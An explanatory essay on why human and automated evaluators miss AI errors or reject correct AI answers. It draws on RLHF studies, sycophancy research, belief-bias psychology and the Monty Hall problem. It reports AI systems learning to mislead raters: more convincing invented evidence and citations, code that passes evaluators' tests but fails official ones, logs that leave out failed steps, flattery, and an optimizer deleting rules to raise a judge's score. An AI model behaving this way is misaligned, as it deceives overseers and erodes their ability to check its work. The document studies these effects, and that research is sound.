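A proof can be sound but prove something other than what was asked. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier version of the system on 30 open problems from researchers and sent the results back to them. Of the 21 results reviewed, 5 were complete solutions and 2 looked promising but still needed checking. The reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs had solved an easier version of it.

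The people who posed the problems could more easily notice misreadings because they knew what they had meant to ask. Someone with only the written problem might have read it the same way as the AI system and accepted the answer. ProofCouncil includes an AI critic that checks proofs before anyone sees them, but Schmitt and colleagues think it is unlikely to catch such misreadings because it interprets the problem the same way as the model that writes the proofs.

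*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) also relied on people who knew the question well. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the two resulting studies and rejected both.

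Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. The original authors had already worked through the question, so they could probably tell when a polished study hadn't answered it. They may also have been less open to approaches that differed from their own. Experts can overcome this, as referees in First Proof gave their highest rating to a proof that took a different approach from the human one. The two cases here are too few to show whether it affected the grades.

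Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that carried out social science research from start to finish on four datasets, including population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts assessed each study. They found critical failures in 72 of 100 studies that the system carried out without human approval at any stage. The failures that the team looked for included questions that the data couldn't answer, made-up references, and conclusions that the study's own numbers didn't support.

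In another 100 runs, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and people had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Only 16 of these runs had critical failures. This large improvement doesn't show how well people find errors, because the team changed several things at once and didn't measure what the approvers did. A smaller follow-up suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped.

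The experts' ratings weren't perfectly consistent either. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged that 35% of the studies in the supervised version lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect. Only 16% had critical failures, so a study could evidently have this flaw without it counting as a critical failure.

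Reviewers miss many errors in human research too. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, or about 29%, and training made little difference. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.71^3 \approx 0.64$). In practice the figure would probably be lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to catch tends to be hard for the others.

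### When the answer key is wrong

Graders can avoid much of this reading by comparing a final answer with a reference answer, but the experts who write reference answers make mistakes. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. Not every error makes a reference answer wrong, since a question can also be ambiguous, but the figure is high for problems that specialists wrote and reviewed.

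As a precaution against this, First Proof had an expert referee each human solution before the test, and the contributors revised some of them in response.

When a reference answer is wrong, a grader who relies on it will reject the right answer, and such false rejections make up a larger share of all rejections as AI systems improve. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and the system's errors are unrelated to them. If the system answers 95 problems correctly, the grader will reject about ten answers, and nearly half of those will be right. If it answers only 20 correctly, the grader will reject about one right answer and 80 wrong ones. A grader who has learned from weaker systems that a mismatch nearly always means an AI error will therefore be wrong much more often with a stronger one. The grader can find out whether the system or the reference is wrong only by working through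 the problem again.

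## How training for human approval affects error detection

When raters notice an error during RLHF, they rate the output lower, and the model becomes less likely to make that kind of error again. An output with an error they miss can get the same rating as a correct one, so training does not discourage the error. The errors that remain after training therefore tend to be ones that raters miss, which makes them harder to find than a random sample of the model's earlier errors.

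### Ten errors, three left

Suppose a model's answers contain ten errors and raters notice seven. Training removes those seven and leaves the other three. The answers are much better, but the share of errors that raters notice has fallen from 70% to zero, even though the raters are as good as before. If training had instead removed seven errors at random, the chance that raters would miss all three remaining errors would be only 1 in 120.

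A reader who finds seven errors in a model's output knows to distrust the rest. If the model is then trained for human approval and the same reader finds no errors, the reader has less reason to be careful.

Training for human approval can add errors that make an answer look better. Suppose a model's answers contain ten errors, and raters notice seven. Training removes those seven, but the model also learns to support its claims with eight invented sources, which raters don't look up. The answers now contain eleven errors, and raters notice none of them. Complaints would have fallen from seven to zero even if the model had invented no sources, so the ratings alone can't show whether the answers improved.

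*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result about raters who see only part of what an AI system does. If the behaviour that earns the best ratings isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults compared with the behaviour that is. With *deceptive inflation*, the system earns better ratings while raters overestimate it more, for example because it leaves a failed step out of its log. With *overjustification*, raters underestimate the system less but its work gets worse, for example because it spends time documenting steps that nobody needed to see.

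Automated judges can cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve its score. The agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but a mislabelled example counted this as a mistake. The program then deleted the tax rules, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. In a single evaluation, the bad label would have produced only one wrong score.

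*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that having an LLM judge work out its own answer first made the results worse in both runs on a task the judge couldn't solve. In one run, the selected answers were exactly as accurate as the judge's own.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. The researchers trained two small language models, one to answer questions and one to write programs.

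The first model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers to each question and arguing for its choice. The second model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

The team used three rewards in training:

- The *task-specific* reward for question answering came from a model that imitated people's earlier judgments of answers and arguments.
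- The *general* reward for question answering came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- The programming reward paid for passing a problem's two easiest tests.

The team chose the programming reward after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

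Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

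| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The rise in false acceptance doesn't come from comparing different questions, because the rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

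The evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient, because leniency alone would have made them reject fewer right outputs. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, they accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 evaluated, which is half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate ($\tfrac{1}{2}(14.3 + 14.4) \approx 14$). They rejected about as many right programs as before ($\tfrac{1}{2}(14.4 - 14.3) \approx 0$). With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones.

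The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

The readers had only three minutes, though, and most people need about fifteen to read 5,000 tokens, so they could only skim the passage for the relevant part. People with more time would probably catch more errors, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain.

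### What changed in the outputs

The programmers evaluating the code tended to look first for parts that would fail in unusual cases, such as a line that looks up an entry beyond the end of a list. These errors were among those the model made less often after training.

The model's wrong programs also did better after training on the evaluators' own tests, which weren't part of its training. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

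The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the reward was modeled on.

In question answering, the model's arguments for wrong answers before training sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, which readers noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent. The model invented evidence in both cases, but what it invented before training was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its inventions were more convincing, such as made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing.

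### Training with a more accurate reward

The team also trained models with accurate rewards. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. On 160 questions randomly chosen from the 250, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

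Flaws in the rewards seem to have caused most of the problem, since reinforcement learning with an accurate reward misled people much less. The programming comparison is more convincing because evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. In question answering, the accurate reward ignored the quality of the arguments, which were generally unconvincing, and readers often chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so false acceptance could stay low even if readers were no better at recognising wrong answers.

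The comparison also can't show which flaw in the rewards mattered. The reward models could have copied human weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues proposed, or lacked information that any competent judge would need.

### Missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering reward models were never given the passages, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The model being trained received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question.

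A model that can't find the answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. In a rerun of the original set-up, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

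When they hid the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing passages. They didn't test whether the model or the prompts made the difference.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, since a person with three minutes can't read it all either, but a poor defence of cutting the passage for the model being trained, which then had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

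The programming experiment had milder versions of these problems. Only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, though the 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense code. The reward also deliberately imitated how evaluators check programs, although a developer would probably use more than two easy tests. The programming result is therefore better evidence than the question-answering results, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment.

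Wen's experiment therefore doesn't show that realistic RLHF makes people this much worse at detecting errors. The effect could still occur, because no people judged the rerun's outputs, and a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to find, as in the example with ten errors.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many wrong answers readers would accept. Before the corrected training, 51 of 100 answers were wrong. If readers accepted 46.7% of them, the rate before training in Wen's experiment, they would accept about 24. After the corrected training, 28 of 100 were wrong. Even if readers accepted 70.2% of these, the rate after training in Wen's experiment, they would accept about 20. Readers would catch a smaller share of the errors but accept fewer wrong answers overall.

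### Evidence from later studies

Later studies have mostly measured how training changes a model's outputs or ratings, not how many errors people notice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a much larger share than before training. The responses also contained more misleading language, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true statements that give a false impression.

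*RLHS* (2025) found that models trained on immediate ratings gave users more immediate satisfaction, but models trained on ratings that took simulated consequences into account were more useful and did better when judged in hindsight. This fits the idea that training on immediate ratings leaves errors that become visible only later.

A hurried rater won't notice an invented source. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with versions whose further training included learning from both examples and preferences. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A program trained to judge answers only by surface features of their citations scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

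But Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". The models may just have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations that they couldn't supply. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it didn't. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

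Raters may also fail to notice mistakes in their own ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. (In the similar experiments by Trouche and colleagues, about half noticed.) When Wu corrupted half of the preference labels used to train a reward model, the answers it scored highest were no better than answers chosen at random. Its scores still kept rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady progress.

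An answer that exploits a reward model's biases may not fool people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI evaluators disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons that tested for biases toward features such as length, jargon and vagueness. These features correlated positively with trained models' preferences (0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). People can tell that something has gone wrong if training fills answers with jargon they dislike.

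The risk is greater when training rewards persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained recent small models to change another model's belief about whether a defendant in an Old Bailey court case would be convicted. After training, the models used more false information and misrepresentation. This is weak evidence about people or ordinary RLHF, because the listener was a model and the reward did not depend on truth. Ordinary raters have weaknesses too, including a preference for agreement, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links to more flattering models.

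Developers can partly avoid human weaknesses by rewarding answers that a program can check, but such checks also miss errors. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to say whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward $b$ without any check. The answer "buggy" earned a reward $r$, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, then on a buggy function

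$$\text{average reward for "buggy"} = pr, \qquad \text{reward for "correct"} = b.$$

The false answer "correct" therefore earns a higher reward on average whenever $b > pr$. One of the models started with $p = 0.735$, so bluffing would have earned it more if the two rewards had been equal ($b = r$). Across this task and two others (a logic task and school mathematics), no training run with $pr > b$ ended with the model bluffing in 80% or more of the cases where it could.

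A much larger reward for answering "buggy" caused the opposite mistake, with the two code models learning to report bugs in programs that had none. When $pr$ was three times $b$, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

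## Why correct answers that contradict common belief are rejected

People notice a sixth finger in an AI picture because they expect five, and the same expectation makes them doubt a genuine photograph of someone who has six. Similarly, a reader who distrusts any written answer that contradicts what they believe will catch many errors but also reject some correct answers.

This distrust is often reasonable, since most claims that contradict well-established knowledge are wrong. It becomes a bias when it distorts how the reader judges the evidence for a claim.

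### Judging an argument by its conclusion

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives two valid arguments that share the false premise that no animals can fly. The first concludes that no cats can fly because cats are animals, and the second concludes that no birds can fly because birds are animals. People call the second argument invalid more often because they don't believe its conclusion, an error known as belief bias.

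*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments with *syllogisms*, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The acceptance rates in the table come from Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015). The last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from those rates, treating invalid arguments as the ones to flag.

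| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% | 0 | 1.41 |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 1.30 | −0.75 |

People accepted nearly all arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they caught nearly all the invalid arguments but also rejected more than half of the valid ones. If half the arguments were valid, they would be right 50% of the time on believable conclusions and 69% on unbelievable ones, so disbelief made them more accurate overall even though they rejected far more valid arguments.

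These figures probably overstate the bias. In the table, belief changes acceptance rates by 65 points on average and validity changes them by only 19, but Evans and colleagues describe the effects of logic in their experiments as equally substantial. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that believability mainly changes how willing people are to accept a conclusion, and that its apparent effect on how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones came from how earlier researchers had analysed their data. If they are right, people are stricter about conclusions they disbelieve but no better at judging whether those conclusions follow logically.

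*Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives an example of an invalid argument that people often accept: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and some other cigarettes were cheap, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. That argument is valid, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion.

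Someone who rejects that argument has a point, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. A conclusion that the reader knows to be false is therefore a good reason to look for a mistake. Here the mistake is in a premise, since plenty of addictive things are cheap. Readers who wrongly blame the logic don't go on to check the premises, so they can miss a surprising conclusion that is true.

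### Why people reject valid arguments

Psychologists disagree about what causes the bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the *selective scrutiny* account, people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. (Trouche and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why people checked their own disguised arguments more carefully.) According to the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and rely on their beliefs when the premises allow the conclusion but don't guarantee it.

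*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* also describes mental-model theory, in which people imagine a situation that fits the premises. They accept a believable conclusion if it is true in that situation. If the conclusion is unbelievable, they try to imagine other situations in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

These accounts explain fairly well why people accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions, but they explain less well why people reject valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Careful checking should show that a valid argument is valid, and there are no counterexamples to find. Confusion about conclusions that are possible but not guaranteed should not matter either, because the premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion. Perhaps people start to check the argument, lose track and fall back on what they already believed.

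Evans and colleagues also had people think aloud. According to *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, belief had the most influence when people began with the conclusion, and people reasoned better when they began with the premises. Better reasoners may prefer to start with the premises, so this doesn't prove that reading order matters. If it does, people will judge an AI answer less fairly when it opens with a surprising conclusion than when it builds up to it.

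González and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rely more on belief under time pressure. They expect this bias to be common among crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they work faster. Developers have used crowd workers to compare answers for RLHF.

### The Monty Hall problem

In 1990 a reader sent a puzzle to Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade* magazine. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. One hides a car, and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door if they want. The puzzle is now called the Monty Hall problem, after a real game show host.

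Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch. About 10,000 readers wrote to the magazine, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates, and most said she was wrong.

She was right, provided that the host always opens a door with a goat that the contestant didn't pick, and chooses at random if there are two such doors. Suppose the contestant picks door 1:

| Car | Door the host opens | Result of staying | Result of switching |
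|---|---|---|---|
| Behind door 1 | 2 or 3 | Car | Goat |
| Behind door 2 | 3 | Goat | Car |
| Behind door 3 | 2 | Goat | Car |

The three positions are equally likely, so switching wins two times out of three.

Most people reason that two closed doors remain, so each must have a 50% chance. When Donald Granberg and Thad Brown put the problem to 228 people for a study published in 1995, only 13% chose to switch. The usual reasoning overlooks that the host's choice is evidence. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. Seeing him open door 3 therefore makes door 2 twice as likely as door 1:

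$$P(\text{car behind 2} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The popular answer, that the two remaining doors are equally likely, is correct if the host doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3, because he would have opened that door half the time wherever the car was. The published question didn't say that the host always opens a door and offers a switch. Vos Savant later reported that very few of the people whose letters she read raised this point, and that nearly all of them insisted that two doors meant even chances.

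The letters show that a correct answer can fail to convince thousands of people even when the proof needs only three cases. They don't show what share of all readers rejected her answer, because people who agreed had little reason to write. The objectors already had a simple answer that felt certain, so many of them probably took her disagreement as proof that she was wrong. Their training in mathematics or science may have made them more confident that the mistake was hers.

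### When disbelief is reasonable

Suppose a reader can't tell directly whether an AI system's answers are right, but has a check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A right answer is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one ($0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5$). This number, the *likelihood ratio* of a pass, measures how strongly a pass supports the answer.

To find out how much to believe an answer after it passes, the reader converts the earlier belief into odds, which are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Bayes' rule then says

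$$\text{odds after the check} = \text{odds before the check} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If the reader thought an ordinary answer was 70% likely to be right, passing the check raises the odds from $70/30 \approx 2.33$ to 10.5, a probability of about 91%. If the reader thought a surprising answer was 5% likely to be right, passing the same check raises the odds from $5/95 \approx 0.053$ to about 0.24, a probability of about 19%. The reader is therefore right to accept the ordinary answer and doubt the surprising one, even though both passed.

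Among 1,000 surprising answers of this kind, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The check passes 45 of the right ones and 190 of the wrong ones, so only 45 of the 235 that pass are right. A reader who accepts only answers that are more likely right than wrong will reject all 235. This rejects 45 correct answers but avoids 190 errors.

Raising a reader's confidence in an answer from 5% to 90% takes much stronger evidence. The odds that the answer is correct must rise from 1:19 to 9:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of $9 \times 19 = 171$. If the answer passes three independent checks of this kind, the combined ratio is $4.5^3 \approx 91$, which raises confidence to about 83%. Passing a fourth increases the ratio to $4.5^4 \approx 410$ and confidence to about 96%.

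The checks have to be independent, meaning that a wrong answer that passes one is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next. Four people who share a misconception don't provide four independent checks. Asking an AI system may also help less than it seems to, because *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models' reasoning also depends on how believable the content is. A model and its user may therefore both reject a correct answer because it is surprising.

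A reader's starting belief should also depend on how often the system's surprising answers have been right. If they have usually been wrong, a reader might reasonably give a new one a 5% chance of being correct. But if a newer system's surprising answers are right 40% of the time, passing one check should raise the reader's belief to 75%, and a reader who still starts at 5% will be far too sceptical. An outdated impression of what the system can do is enough to cause this, even without belief bias.

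### When disbelief distorts the evidence

A biased reader instead misjudges what the check has shown. Suppose the reader sees the surprising answer pass, decides the check must be lax, and treats the pass as if its likelihood ratio were 1.5. One pass then raises a belief of 5% to only about 7%. Reaching 90% would take 13 passes instead of four, although the check is as good as before.

One way to detect this bias is to have readers write down how much a pass should count before they learn which answer passed. An unbiased reader would keep that number whether the answer turned out to be familiar or strange.

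However, it is reasonable to lose some trust in a check that passes an implausible answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the check is broken and passes everything. That chance rises to about 14% after the check passes the 70% answer, but to about 32% after it passes the 5% answer. The reader then needs a different check, because a broken one would pass the same answer again.

An observer often can't tell whether someone who rejects a correct answer is biased or just cautious. Syllogisms give clearer evidence of bias, because people can work out from the premises alone whether the conclusion follows.

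People can also become confident in a wrong belief without reasoning badly, if someone selects evidence that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with 557 people who had to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but a participant might guess that they increase by two. An AI agent then supplied more sequences.

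If the agent picks even numbers at random, it is unlikely to produce several sequences in a row that increase by two, so seeing them would be good evidence for the narrower guess. But an agent that picks sequences to fit the guess will produce them whether or not the guess is right. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfect reasoner who doesn't know about this selection will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

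In the experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw random even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions. The participants never had to judge the correct rule, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people reject correct answers. But someone who has grown more confident in a wrong answer this way will find the right one less believable.

### Corrections that compete with agreement

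If raters give surprising but true answers lower ratings, RLHF can teach models to avoid such answers, much as it taught Wen and colleagues' models to avoid errors that evaluators noticed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how raters respond when a truthful answer contradicts a common belief. Anthropic has since replaced the models they used, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

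The team collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty according to the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. The easiest level includes the claim that vaccines are dangerous. The hardest includes the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which is false because $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$. For each misconception, a model wrote one reply that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user as persuasively as possible. Five crowd workers then chose the reply they thought was better, without looking anything up.

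People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The team also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings. At the hardest level, it preferred the persuasive falsehood to the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all levels, it preferred the falsehood 95% of the time when the correction was a bare statement such as "I don't think that's right."

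The experiment can't separate belief bias from the effect of good writing. The team told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each falsehood and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. A rater with no opinion about irrational numbers might still have found the selected version more convincing. To isolate belief bias, the team would also have needed to test equally persuasive falsehoods that contradicted what people believe.

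The difficulty scale is also crude. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the levels differ only by tiny probabilities. A few of the misconceptions are arguably correct, such as the claim that centrifugal force acts outwards on a rotating object, which is true for someone rotating with it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some may be true and recommend a larger, better-checked set.

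They also studied 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an earlier set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this was one of the best predictors among the 23 features they examined. But people were also more likely to prefer truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

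A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore examined whether the user's claim was valid as well as whether the reply agreed with it. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compare replies. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the winning reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less:

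| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when users made valid factual claims than when they made invalid moral ones. Much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset may therefore have been for agreeing with users who were right. But voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most when users made invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred replies that disagreed with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether human preferences encourage flattery depends on the claims, the users and the instructions to raters.

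An AI model did the grading, and whether a moral claim is "invalid" is more debatable than whether a product is irrational. The grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases, which is good, but grading errors could still affect small gaps such as −2.3.

This work is consistent with the misconception experiment, in which agreeing with the user was always a mistake. It suggests that such cases make up only part of the data that developers train on. But if users are usually right in that data, a model may learn that agreement is rewarded and keep agreeing when a user is wrong and the truth would surprise them.

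### Expecting sensible answers

Belief bias can also prevent people from recognising how an AI system behaves, even when they see its behaviour repeatedly. In an experiment by González and colleagues, 123 crowd workers read questions and short passages and predicted which words an AI model would select as its answer. The researchers had trained one model to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, this model would choose "recorded" instead of "9th century".

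Participants saw the model's actual answer after every prediction, and the analysis left out each person's first 15 predictions to give them time to learn. Even so, those who received no explanations correctly predicted this model's answers only 16% of the time. They predicted the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, about as often as they did for a competent model (46%). They seem to have kept answering the questions themselves, regardless of how the model answered.

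Explanations helped people predict the bad model's answers. When the researchers highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the model's choice, people predicted its answers correctly 58% of the time with one highlighting method, integrated gradients, and 69% with a simpler one, vanilla gradients. This doesn't prove that they understood the model's rule, because the highlights could have revealed the answer. González and colleagues also suggest that participants without explanations may not have tried very hard to find a pattern.

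People did better with integrated gradients than with the other highlighting method when the model was competent (84% against 79%), but worse when the model was bad. Researchers who tested only competent models would probably have recommended integrated gradients, because participants could often predict such a model's answers by working out the right answer themselves.

In a second experiment, participants saw highlights from two models and chose the better model. With integrated gradients, they were right 95% of the time when comparing a competent model with the bad one, but only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing, when comparing it with a mediocre one. González and colleagues think people could no longer rely on their beliefs because both models behaved fairly sensibly. This is probably only part of the explanation, since people who saw vanilla gradients were still right 85%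 of the time.

### Rejecting accurate accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when an AI system makes a judgment they are reluctant to accept. The 373 participants read truthful and deceptive statements, in equal numbers, about experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed lie-detection system, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. Participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

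The researchers made up the system and set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They told participants how accurate it was. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful statement gets a higher score for truthfulness than a randomly chosen lie.

| | System alone | People who saw its verdicts |
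|---|---|---|
| System with 89% accuracy | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| System with 54% accuracy | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The formula used earlier for a choice between two items also converts an AUC into a sensitivity, $d'$. For the accurate system, $d'$ was about 1.8 for the system alone and 1.0 for the people who used it. They would have done much better by copying its verdicts. The small improvement on the inaccurate system was not statistically significant.

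People resisted accusations of lying much more than judgments that someone was truthful. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate system's accusations about 17 points towards "true" on average, but its judgments of truthfulness only about 3 points towards "lie". The more confident an accusation was, the further they moved it.

The effect of confidence is partly arithmetic. Someone who ignored the system and left every answer at the midpoint of the scale would differ from its most confident verdicts by up to 50 points and from its least confident by less than 10. A larger difference from confident verdicts therefore doesn't prove that confidence put people off. But arithmetic alone can't explain why confidence had a clearer effect for accusations than for verdicts of truthfulness when Loconte and colleagues measured only the size of the differences.

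Some of this caution may have been reasonable. The instructions said that the statements came from a collection of truths and lies but didn't give the proportions, and people usually assume that others are honest. Half the statements were lies, so if the accurate system is equally reliable on lies and truths, its accusations were right about 89% of the time. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of $0.89 / 0.11 \approx 8.1$, so a participant who assumed that only one statement in ten was a lie should have put the chance that an accusation was right at about 47%.

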